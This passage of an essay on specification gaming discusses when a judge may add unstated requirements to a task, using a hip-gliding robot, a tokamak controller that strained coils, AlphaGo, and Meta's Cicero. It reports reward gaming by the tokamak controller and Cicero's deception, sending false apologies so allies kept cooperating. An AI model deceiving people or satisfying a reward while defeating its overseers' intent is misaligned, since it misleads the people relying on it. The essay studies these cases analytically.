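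These cases suggest that a solution should work in the conditions where people meant to use it, whether or not the test covered them. A judge shouldn't demand that it work everywhere. Hardly any human solution does, and the evolved antenna would be a poor choice for most other satellites.

### Moving without feet

With the humanoid that slid along on its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground, the movement was real and people can still disagree about whether it counts. The verdict changes with the outcome:

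| Outcome as stated | Did gliding on the hips achieve it? |
|---|---|
| The robot moves forward | Yes |
| The search finds a way to move for every level of foot contact | Yes, including one that had seemed unreachable |
| The robot walks | No, in the ordinary sense of the word |
| The robot can get around a house | Probably not, since a doorstep might stop it |

Dharna and colleagues class the case as an exploit of the environment, which fits the third outcome. But the researchers who ran the experiment were looking for the second. They removed the rule that ended a run when the robot fell to see what the search would find without it. By the aim they stated before the run, the result was an informative success.

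The ordinary meaning of "walking", the task's name, is a fair reason to add "on its feet" to the intended outcome for someone who plans to put the controller in a robot that has to climb stairs. It is a weaker reason in research on movement, where "walking" is often just a convenient name for getting from one place to another. An earlier search found that a six-legged robot could turn upside down and move quickly without its feet touching the ground. This would be useful for a robot with damaged feet, but an outcome that required feet would have excluded it.

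### When to enlarge the outcome afterwards

Nuclear fusion offers a stronger case for adding a requirement. A tokamak is a machine that uses magnetic coils to hold extremely hot gas, or plasma, in place. Researchers working with the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the coils, which had taken physicists years with conventional controllers. In its first success, the network kept the plasma stable for two seconds. According to Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, the physicists had thought this was impossible.

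The controller had done it with coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the controller had found a new strategy, but asked the researchers not to use it again because they were afraid something would break. The researchers took those coils away from the controller and retrained it, and it learned to control the plasma without them.

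The system did achieve the stated outcome, a stable plasma, but nobody had written down the requirement that the machine should survive. Like AlphaGo's Move 37, its solution broke a convention that human experts had followed for years. Engineers had learned to leave those coils alone, and Go players had learned to make that kind of move on the third or fourth line. Breaking an established convention isn't enough to justify a new requirement, because AlphaGo would then have failed too.

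The two conventions had different purposes. Go players kept to the third and fourth lines because they thought it helped them win. AlphaGo won without following that convention, so there was no reason to require it. Engineers avoided the coils to protect the machine from strain, and keeping the plasma stable didn't achieve that. A judge who is tempted to add a requirement to the intended outcome can therefore ask what the requirement would achieve. If it is only a means to an outcome the system has already reached, there is no reason to add it.

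It is reasonable to allow such additions after the event, because nobody can list everything they take for granted. A judge who considered only the written words would mistake an oversight for what people wanted. In the tokamak case, there is also evidence that the requirement existed before the experiment, since engineers who knew about the strain would never have used the coils that way. The physicists had every reason to like the result, so they didn't invent the requirement out of dislike for it.

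The case against adding requirements after seeing a solution is that an outcome that can be extended after each result no longer tests anything. Comparisons also become unfair unless researchers apply the new requirement to earlier systems, some of which may have violated it unnoticed. And a requirement added in the first moments of surprise may rule out a discovery. For example, a Go teacher who stopped the game at Move 37 and banned such moves on the fifth line would have been enforcing the expert consensus.

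People can decide whether to change a task separately from whether the system gamed it. Changing the task from now on needs only a good reason to want something different. Saying that the system gamed the task it had needs evidence that the requirement was already part of what people wanted. When the satellites' orbit changed, the antenna engineers only changed the task. For the tokamak, it seems right both to change the task and to say that the controller gamed the original one. Its strategy satisfied the reward but failed something the physicists had always needed, so it counts as gaming under the 2020 definition, although the controller had no information about mechanical strain and the fault lay in the task.

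### Is the test too lenient?

The tokamak example raises a more general objection. Because the divergence test depends only on outcomes, a system would pass even if it reached the stated outcome by deceiving people, breaking rules or taking reckless risks. People who hire a builder would usually object to a forged permit even if the house was finished.

One reply is that the test is only meant to detect whether a system gamed its task. A system can behave badly without doing that, and a judge can condemn its method on other grounds. For example, researchers study damage to things outside the task, such as a vase in a robot's way, separately as side effects. This is true, but it won't satisfy someone who wanted the test to identify the behaviour they were worried about.

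A better reply is that people can include limits on the method in the outcome. For example, the outcome could be "a house with a valid permit" or "a stable plasma, with no coil under more than a given strain". A forged permit or an overloaded coil then means that part of the outcome is missing, so the ordinary test applies. The causal-path test, which checks whether the reward came through the intended outcome, catches some of the same cases. But it wouldn't catch the tokamak controller, which earned its reward by keeping the plasma stable.

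One drawback of writing limits into the outcome is that somebody has to think of them first. Nobody had named the coils before the tokamak experiment, though it was easy to do so afterward.

A limit can also exclude good solutions. The rule that ends a run when a simulated robot falls is useful because, without it, a robot might walk well for ten seconds and then thrash on the floor, and the penalties for thrashing would make it harder to learn that the first ten seconds were good. But the rule also excluded every gait that doesn't keep the torso high. Similarly, taking the auxiliary coils away from the tokamak controller prevented any gentle use of them that might have helped.

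A system can also follow the wording of the limit without serving its purpose. Meta's program Cicero played the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Its designers made its messages match its plans, so it generally didn't lie about them. Zijlstra reports that when Cicero planned to attack an ally, it generated honest messages about the attack, but a second filter rejected them all because sending them would have been a bad move, so Cicero sent nothing. In the next round, if it still needed the ally's help, it would often apologise for not having seen the ally's message in time. The ally often believed this and kept cooperating.

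Whether Cicero gamed the limit depends on the limit's purpose. Zijlstra explains it as good strategy, because players who lie too often lose their allies' trust. Cicero's silence served that purpose well, at least as long as Cicero didn't use the same excuse twice on one player. If the purpose was to have a program that people could trust, the silence and the false excuse defeated it. The rule that messages must agree with plans had become a proxy for honesty, and a judge would have to return to the first step and write down what the rule measured.

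Limits on method often take more work to check than results. A judge can test a cap set without knowing anything about the program that built it, and can see who won a game of Go from the final position. But checking whether a controller strained a coil requires measuring the strain throughout the run, and checking whether a negotiator was honest requires reading its messages alongside its plans. It therefore makes sense to add only the limits that people would still insist on after seeing a good result.
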